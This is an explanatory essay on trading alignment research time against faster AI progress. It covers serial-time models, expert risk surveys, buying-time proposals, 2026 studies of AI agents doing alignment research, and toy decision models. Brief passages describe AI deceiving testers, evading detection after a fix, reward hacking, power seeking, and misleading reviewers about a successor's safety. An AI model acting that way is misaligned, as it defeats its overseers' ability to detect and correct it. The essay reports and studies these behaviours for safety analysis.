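# Should time for alignment research be given up in the hope that AI is less dangerous than it looks?

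## The trade between research time and hoped-for safety

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build AI systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Some of the people building these systems think they could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity if they arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe. Anything that speeds up AI therefore leaves safety researchers less time. People still do a good deal of work that speeds it up, and they often give safety as the reason. They say either that the danger is smaller than it looks or that their work will make AI less dangerous.

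Suppose a researcher finds a training technique that makes today's models follow instructions more closely and mislead their users less. It also makes the models more useful, so they sell better, draw more investment and give other developers something to build on. She guesses that publishing it would bring much more powerful AI forward by some months. She can publish, keep the technique inside her company, or drop the work. She doesn't know what other people would have done with those months, how dangerous the powerful AI will be, or whether her technique will still work on it, and the right choice depends on all three.

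*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and *takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which may be slow or fast. *Timelines* are estimates of how long it will be until AGI or superintelligence arrives, so an action that brings either closer "shortens timelines". The *catastrophe probability* is the chance that launching advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

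Whether a few months is a lot depends on the timeline. For AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest round of a survey that the group has run since 2016, researchers said in December 2024 when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is a higher bar than AGI. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives 2042 as the year by which they thought it as likely as not; in the 2016 round the year was 2061. Counting from 2026, six months is about 3% of the time left until 2042. But in a poll of 103 AI researchers by the outlet Cybernews, which the Romanian site Playtech described in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), nearly a quarter expected AGI within two years, and six months would be a quarter of that. (Another 22% thought AGI exists already, so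 the word leaves people a lot of room.)

### Actions that use up time

The actions in dispute are mostly of these kinds:

- Doing safety research that also makes AI systems more capable, as in the researcher's case. The safety gain and the speed-up come from the same piece of work, and nobody can keep one and throw the other away.
- Publishing results. In December 2022 Rob Bensinger, in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, wrote up the views of Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. On Soares's account private work also shortens timelines, because information leaks, but it may shorten them a lot less. A commenter added that the bare news that something works can set others looking for the method, and Bensinger agreed.
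- Founding, funding or joining a leading AI company, perhaps to make it more careful. Soares thinks that being more careful than competitors does not come close to making up for adding one more company to the race.
- Opposing a pause in AI development, or ending one, a choice that AI companies faced in earnest in 2026.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes ways that funders, chip makers, regulators, journals and individual scientists could slow AI development. Nearly every one of these methods can also be reversed to speed it up. For example, a funder can provide or withhold millions, and a company can share research that helps its competitors or stop sharing it.

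Soares argues that small decisions not to speed things up add to the time humanity has, even if nobody else reciprocates. A researcher who withholds an idea can delay its effect by up to a year, even if somebody else will publish it next year. That delay may matter only a little, but she can try to estimate how much. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to overlook such gains because they treat any force above zero as unlimited, and so count a temporary delay as no delay at all.

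### Two hopes that need different evidence

A person who takes one of these actions may be relying on either of two beliefs, which are easy to confuse.

The *low-risk hope* is the belief or hope that AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe than it appears, whatever anyone does. Suppose an engineer joins the training team of a leading AI company because she puts the chance of disaster at about 1%. She does not claim that her work will make AI safer. She thinks the months she takes from alignment research would have made little difference.

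The *safer-AI hope* is that a particular action will itself make AI less dangerous, even though it shortens timelines. The researcher with the training technique has this hope if she expects the technique to keep working when models become far more capable. She may well think the risk is 30% and want the technique used for that reason.

The engineer needs evidence about AI in general, such as evidence that alignment is easier than pessimists believe or that takeoff will be slow enough for people to notice and repair mistakes. The researcher needs to know whether her technique changes how a model behaves everywhere or only in the situations that developers test, whether it holds up on stronger models, whether someone else would have found it soon anyway, and how many months of research time would be lost by publishing it. A survey of expert opinion on the size of the risk gives the engineer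 some help but the researcher almost none.

The hopes also conflict. If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, a technique can reduce it by at most one percentage point, so hoping that the risk is low removes most of the case for calling the action a safety measure. A technique could reduce the risk by much more if the probability is 50%, but the lost months of research would probably be more valuable too.

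### Three answers

Soares opposes giving up research time, at least for now. He accepts that more capable systems would teach researchers something about alignment, and that they will have to learn some of it by trial and error with working AGI. But in his view some errors would kill everyone, so researchers need to know beforehand which ones to avoid. He expects them to have at most a few years once AGI arrives, which is too short to invent a field from scratch but might be enough to finish a detailed plan. He thinks that when capabilities work helps alignment, it helps with tasks that many people can do in parallel, but alignment research is short of serial time, the calendar time it needs when each step depends on the one before. He also saw no lack of systems to study, since people were already far from understanding the models of 2022. He does not oppose AGI itself, and thinks that never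 building it would lose nearly all of the future's value.

Others would give up research time for a large enough gain in safety. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, an earlier essay by Soares, doubted that the effect on timelines is what matters most about AI research. The commenter cared more about the period between when people understand the basic shape of what will lead to AGI and when it becomes strongly superintelligent, and guessed that each doubling of that period could be worth 0.5 to 1% of the future. Keeping the systems people build close to the limit of what is possible might lengthen it. If so, an action could bring AGI forward and still be worth taking. A commenter on Bensinger's essay defended capabilities research that is kept private, arguing that an alignment researcher who did not understand how neural networks learn would be worse at the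 job, and that the same should hold for newer discoveries about how to build intelligent systems. Grace records a related argument that safety work may go best just before dangerous AI exists, which would favor getting close and then stopping, though that plan requires someone able and willing to stop.

A third group sees early arrival as good in itself, because people die while they wait for what advanced AI could do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed this argument at length. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts and from forecasters with strong track records. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes forecasts that, with rapid progress, over a million fewer people would die from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and life expectancy would rise by ten years. Some people add that advanced AI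 would help against other threats to humanity's survival. People in this group have to believe that the probability of catastrophe is small enough, though not necessarily tiny, or that waiting would lower it so little, that delay wouldn't justify the deaths in the meantime.

### How large experts think the risk is

All of these people need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and expert estimates differ enough that almost anyone can find support for theirs. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and Portfolio gives the mean as 18.3%. About a quarter of the researchers answered 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania puts the lower quartile at 1% and the highest answers at 100%. Some researchers therefore share the engineer's estimate of 1%, while others agree with a colleague who thinks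 that her employer is running a 25% risk of human extinction.

Individual researchers also disagree widely about the risk. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, shared his concern. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives estimates from Hubinger, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, though it takes Williams's from a press report. In an older list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the lowest estimate is under 0.01%, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and the highest is 99.9%, from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety. Eliezer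 Yudkowsky of MIRI is second highest, at over 95%.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave separate forecasts for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress, and the institute defined a catastrophe by the number of deaths.

| Whose estimate | Outcome | Period or condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
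| Median researcher, AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Same panel | Same outcome | By 2100, rapid progress | 10% |
| Same panel | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
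| Hubinger | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Williams (reported) | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The same panel gave both 62% and 2%, which is a good reason to check what "catastrophe" means before repeating an estimate. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, but the paper counts outcomes far less severe than the end of humanity as catastrophes.

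The fivefold difference in estimated risk between slow and rapid progress bears most directly on the trade. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But the two scenarios also differ in how capable AI becomes. In the slow scenario it remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. Part of the eight-percentage-point difference therefore comes from the presence of a more dangerous AI, so it doesn't measure how much the risk would rise if AGI arrived a few months earlier.

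People disagree about how far to trust the surveys. AI Impacts sent invitations to nearly 20,000 addresses, and about one in ten people replied. It thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less, and the answers were more than 18 months old when it released them. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the previous round because they thought that asking about extinction promotes the idea. AI Impacts points out in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question drew similar answers in 2023, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question stayed to the end. This addresses concerns about exact wording and people dropping out, but not about people who would never have raised extinction unprompted. There seem to be many of them. Portfolio mentions a different survey, of more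 than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when the question was open. Some of them could still put the risk at 10% while worrying day to day about something else.

The wording of survey questions affects the dates experts give. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts found that the median year moved from 2042 to 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task.

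More discussion may not bring estimates of the risk together. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, sceptics and worried forecasters examined each other's reasons and ended about as far apart as they began, by roughly 20 percentage points. Researchers also disagree about how fast they want AI to develop. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, although 72% wanted more safety research.

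A low estimate of the risk does not always support the low-risk hope, because the forecaster may be assuming that people will restrict AI. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay suggested that some optimistic forecasters already assume governments will ban or curb the technology, and some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before a catastrophe could happen. Williams said his 70% was conditional on the opposite, but most people who give a number do not state their assumptions. The low-risk hope concerns how dangerous AI is regardless of what anyone does, so an estimate of 2% that depends on other people slowing down does not give the forecaster a reason to speed up.

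## What a year of time is worth to alignment research

In his 2022 note on differential technological development, the policy of pushing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, Soares illustrates his claim about serial time with a hypothetical in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (Soares thinks it would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 calendar years. These four can be done in parallel, but hiring more people wouldn't shorten any of them.

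If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can finish with a year to spare. Suppose a published result completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer. Nine-tenths of the labor is now done, but the field still fails because the long pieces take 25 years and only 24 are left. The result was also worth less than it looked, because 40 people could have done the whole job in 25 years. Thirty-six of them could have covered the 180 five-year pieces by doing five each, while the other four did the long pieces.

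Soares chose these numbers to make a point that depends on a sharp threshold. If AGI is 26 years off, losing two years leaves too little time to finish. The loss makes no difference if AGI is 40 years off, since 38 years is plenty, or if it is ten years off, since nobody could have finished anyway. But nobody knows that the long pieces take 25 years. If, purely as an illustration, the serial work is equally likely to take any length of time from 0 to 50 years, the chance of finishing is the number of years available divided by 50.

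| Years until AGI | If the serial work takes exactly 25 years | If it is equally likely to take anything from 0 to 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Researchers can finish | 80% |
| 26 | Researchers can finish | 52% |
| 24 | Too late | 48% |
| 16 | Too late | 32% |
| 10 | Too late | 20% |

Each lost year now lowers the chance of finishing the serial work by two percentage points, and six months lowers it by one. In principle, then, giving up time could be worthwhile if it improved something else enough. Suppose success requires both the serial work and everything else, and everything else has a 60% chance of going well. With 26 years, the overall chance is 52% of 60%, or about 31%. An action that uses up two of those years leaves the overall chance unchanged if it raises the 60% to 65%. Under the sharp threshold, no improvement in everything else could make up for the lost time.

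The even spread leaves out the case of someone who is sure that the serial work takes at least 20 years and that AGI will arrive in five. That person has no reason to protect those five years. Soares partly acknowledges this in a footnote, where he says that having decades for research would mean AGI comes later than his median forecast, but that if humanity succeeds, he expects it to have had more time. So the years he wants to protect are mostly in futures where AGI comes late, and those futures should count for less as he becomes more confident that it will come early.

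### Which work is serial

Soares's clearest example of parallel work is what he calls "AI psychologizing". If developers built minds that people could partly understand, and had good tools for looking inside them, a large enough group of researchers could divide up the study of how such a mind thinks. His clearest example of serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimization. Much current research falls between the two. His rule of thumb is that work is easier to divide among people the closer it is to observing how today's systems behave, and takes longer, however many people work on it, the more it depends on a good theoretical framework.

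His evidence is the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts that anyone finds something like general relativity unless a researcher goes away for years to rethink the basic ideas. He also thinks fields often form around slightly wrong concepts, and that replacing them takes a new generation, trained in the old framework but young enough to see past it. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years will not be enough, no matter how many people join.

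This is an argument from analogy, and even sympathetic readers had trouble defining its terms. One commenter restated the model as three consecutive stages that each take at least five years however many people work on them, for a minimum of 15 years. Moving AGI from 16 years away to 14 is therefore fatal in this version too. But extra labor helps somewhat in this version, because it can shorten a stage to five years, and reducing the five-year minimum would be as good as adding time. The most important open question about the model is now whether AI can lower that minimum.

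Soares doesn't oppose all safety research that might speed up AI. He is more favorable toward theoretical work on the foundations of agency, even though it could lead to more capable systems, because he thinks it makes progress on the serial part of alignment research. He would still want those researchers to keep a major advance to themselves.

Soares accepts that more capable AI would teach researchers something, and that some of the work, though not all, has to wait for AGI. In the 2022 essay that Rob Bensinger wrote from his notes, Soares also argues that if humanity does manage alignment, it will probably be because somebody made at least one major discovery that is not on the usual path to more capable AI and does not depend on progress along it.

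The argument depends mostly on the last claim. If building larger models produced the missing insight, hurrying would bring both the insight and the danger sooner, and the lost years might not matter. Soares thinks hurrying brings only the danger sooner. He also expects AGI to coincide with what he calls a "sharp left turn", a sudden change in AI systems after which patterns that researchers found in weaker systems may no longer hold. A commenter on his earlier note thought this view was left over from when people expected a very fast takeoff. The commenter expected progress after the first jump to be slow and smooth enough for experiments to be the better guide.

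### Leaving safety to the last stage

Some safety work can only happen at the end of AGI development. Nobody can check what a bug in a given line of an AGI's source code would do until that code exists. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives this example in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* and agrees that such work is unavoidable, but he objects to two conclusions that people draw from this.

One argument for giving up time is that the last stage should come soon, so that the important work can begin. Byrnes compares this to having every alignment researcher hibernate for some years and then carry on. They would do better to stay awake, do what they can in the meantime, and still do the last-stage work when its time comes. When other safety researchers ask Byrnes how he thinks AGI will work, and say that knowing would help their research, he declines to answer if the answer might also help someone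 build it. He reasons that somebody will publish the missing piece sooner or later, and that there is plenty else to do until then.

The other conclusion is that resources should move from today's researchers to future ones, who will know more about how AGI works. Byrnes agrees that they will, but he expects them to be in a desperate hurry, because if they don't launch AGI soon, someone less careful probably will. More money won't speed up the research much, because concepts take years to develop and more years to gain acceptance, tools take time to build and debug, and a field that hires too fast ends up with people who still need training. When AGI is that close, it will also be too late to switch designs, since a rival approach could hardly catch up with one that is nearly finished. Even a team that repeatedly saw an early AGI deceive its testers might have no idea how to stop it, or might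 apply a fix that only makes it better at not getting caught.

Soares similarly imagines a debate with a capabilities researcher who plans to stop at the brink of dangerous AI. The researcher argues that even if few calendar years remain by then, there will be far more researcher-years, because the best minds and a lot of money will move to alignment once there is a misaligned AI to study. Soares doubts this, and says that even if it were true, the added labor would be of a kind that isn't scarce.

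A commenter complained that hardly anyone believes the hibernation argument as Byrnes describes it. Byrnes then discussed a better version at more length, which holds that if the last stage comes early, it may also be slower because less unused computing power will have piled up. He replied that this depends on guessing which shortage will hold AGI back, and he expects it won't be computing power.

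Another commenter argued that Byrnes's comparison overlooks how the set of leading companies may change during a delay. Suppose that three companies have the most powerful models, that one of them cares mainly about safety, and that AI is about to do most research. About a third of the automated research might then go to safety. If this happens two years later, after two more large technology companies and three startups have caught up, the share might be an eighth. An earlier start could then produce more alignment research in total, even though it loses two years of human work. The commenter acknowledged how much this assumes. The AI has to be trustworthy and good at alignment research, and companies have to resist automating whatever is easiest to automate, all of which was guesswork in 2022 and 2023.

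### Replies to the serial model

The most direct way to reject the model is to deny that alignment includes long pieces of work that researchers can do before the systems exist. A commenter on Bensinger's essay compared alignment research to safety research for nuclear fusion, which nobody can do separately from research on making fusion work. Questions such as how an AI will learn or extend a concept to new cases are about capabilities, and theorists who try to answer them without experiments will make mistakes they can't detect.

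The same commenter imagined a fifth of capabilities researchers, the ones most worried about safety, leaving to work on alignment for five years. The commenter thought this would slow AI by only 5 to 10%, because the remaining researchers would pick up much of the work and half of progress comes from computing power. The commenter also expected the researchers who left to struggle because they would have nothing concrete to study. Capabilities work would be left to people who didn't worry about safety, and they would be used to ignoring the alignment field by the time AGI was close.

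The point about selection is good, and Soares's model doesn't account for it. But 5 to 10% is not obviously small. On a 26-year timeline it is 1.3 to 2.6 years, about the same as the two years that decide the outcome in Soares's example. The commenter can call the delay minor only because they have already rejected the serial pieces. A reader of Byrnes's essay took a middle position, arguing that alignment research would at some point have stalled if machine learning had frozen at its 2007 level for 50 years, but that the field is very far from learning all it can from current systems.

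Others objected that nearly all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be the most serial work people do, while engineering can speed up greatly when more people join, as it does in wartime. A defender of the model replied that there was a reason for this. Engineers can work in parallel once they know what they are building, but nobody yet knew what a solution to alignment would involve, even in principle.

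This reply is weaker if researchers never need a full theory. One commenter suggested that alignment might advance as a craft. Researchers would learn to align current systems well enough to use them, then use those systems to help align slightly stronger ones, and so on. This works only if the craft stays ahead of capabilities at every step, which requires a slow takeoff and developers willing to wait for alignment work.

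A different reply accepts that time matters but values a particular stretch of it, the interval between understanding what will lead to AGI and reaching strong superintelligence. The commenter wanted to lengthen this interval and put each doubling at 0.5 to 1% of the future's value. If the interval is four years, stretching it to five is about a third of a doubling, worth roughly 0.16 to 0.32%. The illustrative figure for each year of serial time is two percentage points. Someone who accepted both figures would need two to four doublings, turning four years into 16 to 64, to justify giving up a single earlier year. The commenter wouldn't accept the two-point figure, but the comparison gives an idea of how little early time has to be worth for the exchange to make sense.

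Two people questioned the interval itself. One expected it to be negative, because people might build superintelligence before they understood what it was made of. The other asked why capabilities research by safety-minded people should lengthen the interval, since that research might bring the end closer by as much as the beginning.

### AI researchers in 2026

The model in Soares's note included only humans. Some AI companies now have AI systems doing alignment research, and the people running these projects describe the shortage differently than he does. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has many more exciting directions than people to pursue them. This is a shortage of labor, which Soares says is not what is holding alignment back. They built AI agents to study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as supervisor, and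 report that the agents did better than human researchers.

In the fullest test so far, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of other models. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), power seeking, and exploiting a scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants.

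For each failure, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method and write it up as a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Claude, checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip, sent the model to a separate program for scoring, and posted the result where the other four could build on it.

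The score is the share of the "safety gap" that a method closes. On a test where the untrained model gets 0.4 and a perfect model gets 1, a method that reaches 0.7 closes half the gap. The researchers used three to five such tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closes 81% of the gap on one test and 1% on another scores 9%, where an ordinary average would give 41%. The researchers also excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

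Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always did better than no treatment when another AI probed the models in simulated conversations.

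Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison between the agents and people as a direct contest. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with 2.5 years' experience on average, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. On deception, Anthropic compares 85% for Claude with 20% for humans, but the 20% is an average over six people's ideas, and Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best of those ideas.

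In a further trial, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours and over 50 attempts, it reached a score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. The craft view depends on steps like this, in which one AI helps align a more capable one. The step was small, though, as the two models score 156 and 158 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI.

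Most of this is parallel work in Soares's sense, because nobody had to invent a new way of thinking about minds. People chose the failures and assembled the tests, which mattered a great deal because methods that the agents tuned on a single test did not carry over to others. The agents mostly refined methods already in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used one established family of techniques. Their proposals did not become more varied as scores rose.

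The agents worked in sequence as well as in parallel, reading each result before trying the next thing. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing their shared forum cut the share of the gap they closed from 23.3% to 17.1%. A human team might need months for a chain of experiments that these agents ran in two days. So AI can already shorten the minimum time needed for sequential work of one kind, where each step is short and a program can score the result.

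It is unclear how much of alignment is like that. Chen and colleagues worry that it may not be much. Some failures are so new or rare that no test for them exists. Others may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. Each experiment would then take days too, so an agent could not try hundreds of ideas. They fear that alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They also weakened their claims between versions of the paper. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and relied on "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" to decide whether a fix works. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, and the text refers only to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations".

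The rest of alignment research may have no trustworthy score at all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) separates "crisp" tasks, where experts can verify success, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. On the worst of the fuzzy tasks, human judgment errs systematically. The paper puts two essential jobs in that class: deciding what a test result implies about an AI that nobody can safely test for real, and combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake. An AI trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Even without trying to sabotage anything, it could produce a convincing case that a dangerous successor is safe.

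Bowkis and colleagues use a historical example that also bears on time. Physicists went on believing in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity 18 years later forced them to give it up. Physicists could safely wait for the correction, but in alignment the observation that exposes the error might be the catastrophe.

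If AI learns to do conceptual work that people can trust, research time before that point becomes much less valuable. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast as a person could do 25 years of solitary rethinking in two and a half. Losing two years of human work before such AI arrives would set research back about as much as losing ten weeks of the AI's work afterwards. The August study gives some reason to expect this kind of help with experiments, but very little reason to expect it with conceptual work.

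Early conceptual work might keep some of its value even then. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that research people can't finish in time can still guide later AI researchers, so that the choice of what to work on depends less on the AI's own judgment. One critic guessed that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of ten. Others pointed out that someone has to trust the AI that finishes the job, and that AI companies may not devote computing power to a line of research they don't respect. The argument is a reason not to give up early years too lightly, but it also implies that unfinished work can keep some value, which the sharp version of Soares's model doesn't allow.

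### Buying time

If time is so valuable, perhaps some alignment researchers should try to gain more of it instead of doing research. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez proposed this in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022). They thought that about 20% of alignment researchers were already working to slow AI down or make its developers more cautious, and recommended raising that to 40 to 60%. Their examples of such work included talking to researchers at the leading companies, building tests that reveal when a model is dangerous, and running experiments that make theoretical worries concrete enough for skeptics to take seriously.

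Larsen and colleagues argue mainly that a year's delay gives the whole field another year, including the best researchers, who they think may be worth more than 50 to 100 times as much as the median one. A median researcher may therefore do more good by delaying AGI than by working on alignment directly. Larsen's group most wants a delay near the end, such as one caused by a test that catches a nearly finished AGI misbehaving and makes its developers stop. The field would then be larger and better informed, and it might have AI assistants that make a year of research five to ten times as valuable. A general slowdown today also adds time for research that must be done in sequence, and gives the field longer to grow and learn before AGI arrives. But the extra year comes before such assistants exist and before researchers know what design AGI will have. Nick Bostrom also divides safety progress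 into stages that go at different speeds.

A commenter called Linch argued that buying time should be about 100 times less efficient than research, because there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing capabilities, both rough guesses from 2022. Another commenter, Emrik, replied that the number of people advancing capabilities cancels out. The total alignment work done is the number of researchers, times their rate of work, times the time they have. One average researcher out of 300 does about 0.3% of the field's work, so someone who spends a year buying time contributes as much as that researcher does in a year if they delay AGI by 0.3% of a year, or a little over a day.

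The two calculations are closer than they look. If 30,000 people contribute equally to progress, removing one of them for a year delays AGI by about 18 minutes. A delay of a little over a day therefore takes the equivalent of removing 100 people for a year, which is Linch's figure. Under the earlier guess that losing a fifth of the researchers slows progress by only 5 to 10%, the same delay takes 200 to 400 people. Nobody could persuade that many researchers one at a time, but a test that makes a leading company postpone a release by a month would cause a delay many times as long. So the proposal depends on a few interventions with very large effects, and it is odd that Larsen and colleagues expected the rewards of buying time to be less concentrated at the top than those of research.

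Emrik's formula also treats a year of work by 300 people as equal to two years of work by 150, which is true only of work that can be done in parallel. If Soares is right, a day of delay is worth more than the formula implies, because no number of extra researchers could replace it. AI agents working on alignment would also make a day of delay more valuable, because more research would get done in that day, if people can trust the results.

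Linch was not persuaded that opponents cancel out. Companies would gladly adopt alignment if it required little sacrifice, but a request to stop building AGI runs against the interests of everyone who builds it, and getting them to stop becomes harder as their number grows. Larsen and colleagues worried more that slowing the most careful companies would let a less careful one win, which Larsen thought was the strongest argument against their proposal. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, thought Larsen's group had reinvented AI governance without learning what people in that field already knew, and that an influx of newcomers who understood neither the technical problem nor the politics could easily do harm. Emrik at first called the point about giving everyone a year probably the most important thing they had ever read on the forum, but later added a note that they had become much less optimistic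 about buying time.

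## Weighing the trade when the size of the risk is unknown

The value of two more years of alignment research depends on how hard alignment is, and nobody deciding whether to give up those years knows that. If alignment is easy, researchers will manage without them. If it is close to impossible, two more years probably won't be enough. The extra time matters most if the difficulty is somewhere in between. A small model can show how to decide without knowing which of these is true. Its numbers are all invented and serve only to show which beliefs change the decision.

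### A hope that shrinks both sides

Suppose a worried researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, in which case the risk of catastrophe would be 2%. She gives a 30% chance to a middling case with a 50% risk, and a 20% chance to a hard case with a 95% risk. To get her overall estimate, she multiplies each risk by the chance of that case and adds the results: 1% + 15% + 19% = 35%.

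She has a training technique, and publishing it would bring AGI two years closer. Losing those years would add nothing to the risk in the easy case, 8 percentage points in the middling case, and 1 point in the hard case, where things will almost certainly go wrong anyway. Weighted by her credences (the probabilities she gives to the cases), the added risk comes to 2.6 points. The technique helps only in the middling case, where it cuts the risk by 10 points, which is a weighted reduction of 3.0 points. Publishing therefore lowers her overall risk by 0.4 points, so she should publish it.

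An optimist faces the same decision but assigns an 80% probability to the easy case, 12% to the middling one and 8% to the hard one. The optimist's overall risk estimate is 15.2%, not far below the average answer in the AI Impacts survey.

| | Worried researcher | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in easy, middling, hard | 50%, 30%, 20% | 80%, 12%, 8% |
| Overall risk | 35% | 15.2% |
| Cost of losing two years | 2.6 points | 1.04 points |
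| Gain from a 10-point cut in the middling case | 3.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Net gain | 0.4 points | 0.16 points |
| Net gain if the cut is only 8 points | −0.2 points | −0.08 points |

The optimist expects to lose less by giving up research time, but also to gain less from the technique, because it only helps in a case that the optimist thinks is unlikely. The optimist and the pessimist should therefore both publish if the technique's cut in risk is 10 points and refuse if it is 8, with the dividing line at about 8.7. This is a *risk–risk trade*, a choice that lowers catastrophe risk in one way and raises it in another. Hoping that the risk is low shrinks both sides of such a trade by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which side is larger.

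If the only benefit of an action is safety, it is a mistake to argue that the risk is probably small and that humanity can therefore spare the time. A small risk makes the decision matter less, since 0.16 points is less than 0.4, but it isn't a reason to publish.

### When optimism does change the answer

The researcher and the optimist agree because of two assumptions in the table: nothing changes in the easy case, and both people think the middling case is one and a half times as likely as the hard one. Without these assumptions, they can disagree.

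Suppose a different technique cuts the risk by only 7 points in the middling case but also lowers it from 2% to 1.5% in the easy case. The researcher expects to gain 2.35 points and lose 2.6, so she refuses. The optimist expects to gain 1.24 and lose 1.04, and accepts. The half-point improvement in the easy case is small, but it matters more to the optimist, who thinks that case is 80% likely.

Lost time could matter in the easy case too, perhaps because alignment is easy only when there is enough time to do it. If losing two years adds half a point of risk in that case, the researcher puts the added risk from the original technique at 2.85 points and still publishes. The optimist's estimate of the added risk rises to 1.44 points, more than the 1.2 gained, so the optimist now refuses.

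Optimism can also shift credence from the hard case to the middling one. If the researcher becomes convinced that alignment is less likely to be hard and more likely to be middling, her credences might change to 50% easy, 40% middling and 10% hard. A cut of 8.5 points, which was not quite enough for her to accept the trade before, is now enough. Someone who thinks alignment is either easy or nearly impossible may refuse a trade that the researcher accepts, even though they see less risk overall. With credences of 75%, 5% and 20%, their overall risk is 23%, compared with the researcher's 35%, but the original technique lowers it by only 0.5 points while the lost time raises it by 0.6.

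The hope that risk is low matters most when earlier AGI is good in itself, for instance because it would save people who would otherwise die waiting. Suppose that arriving two years earlier is worth as much as a 2-point reduction in catastrophe risk, and that the action does nothing for safety. The researcher refuses because, on their estimates, losing the research time adds 2.6 points of risk. The optimist accepts because, on theirs, it adds only 1.04. If the other two cases keep their proportions, anyone who gives the easy case a probability above about 62% should accept, even though their overall estimate of the risk could be as high as 27%. The engineer who joins a leading company because she puts the danger at 1% needs an argument of this kind, since her low estimate makes the loss of research time less serious but doesn't supply a benefit to justify it.

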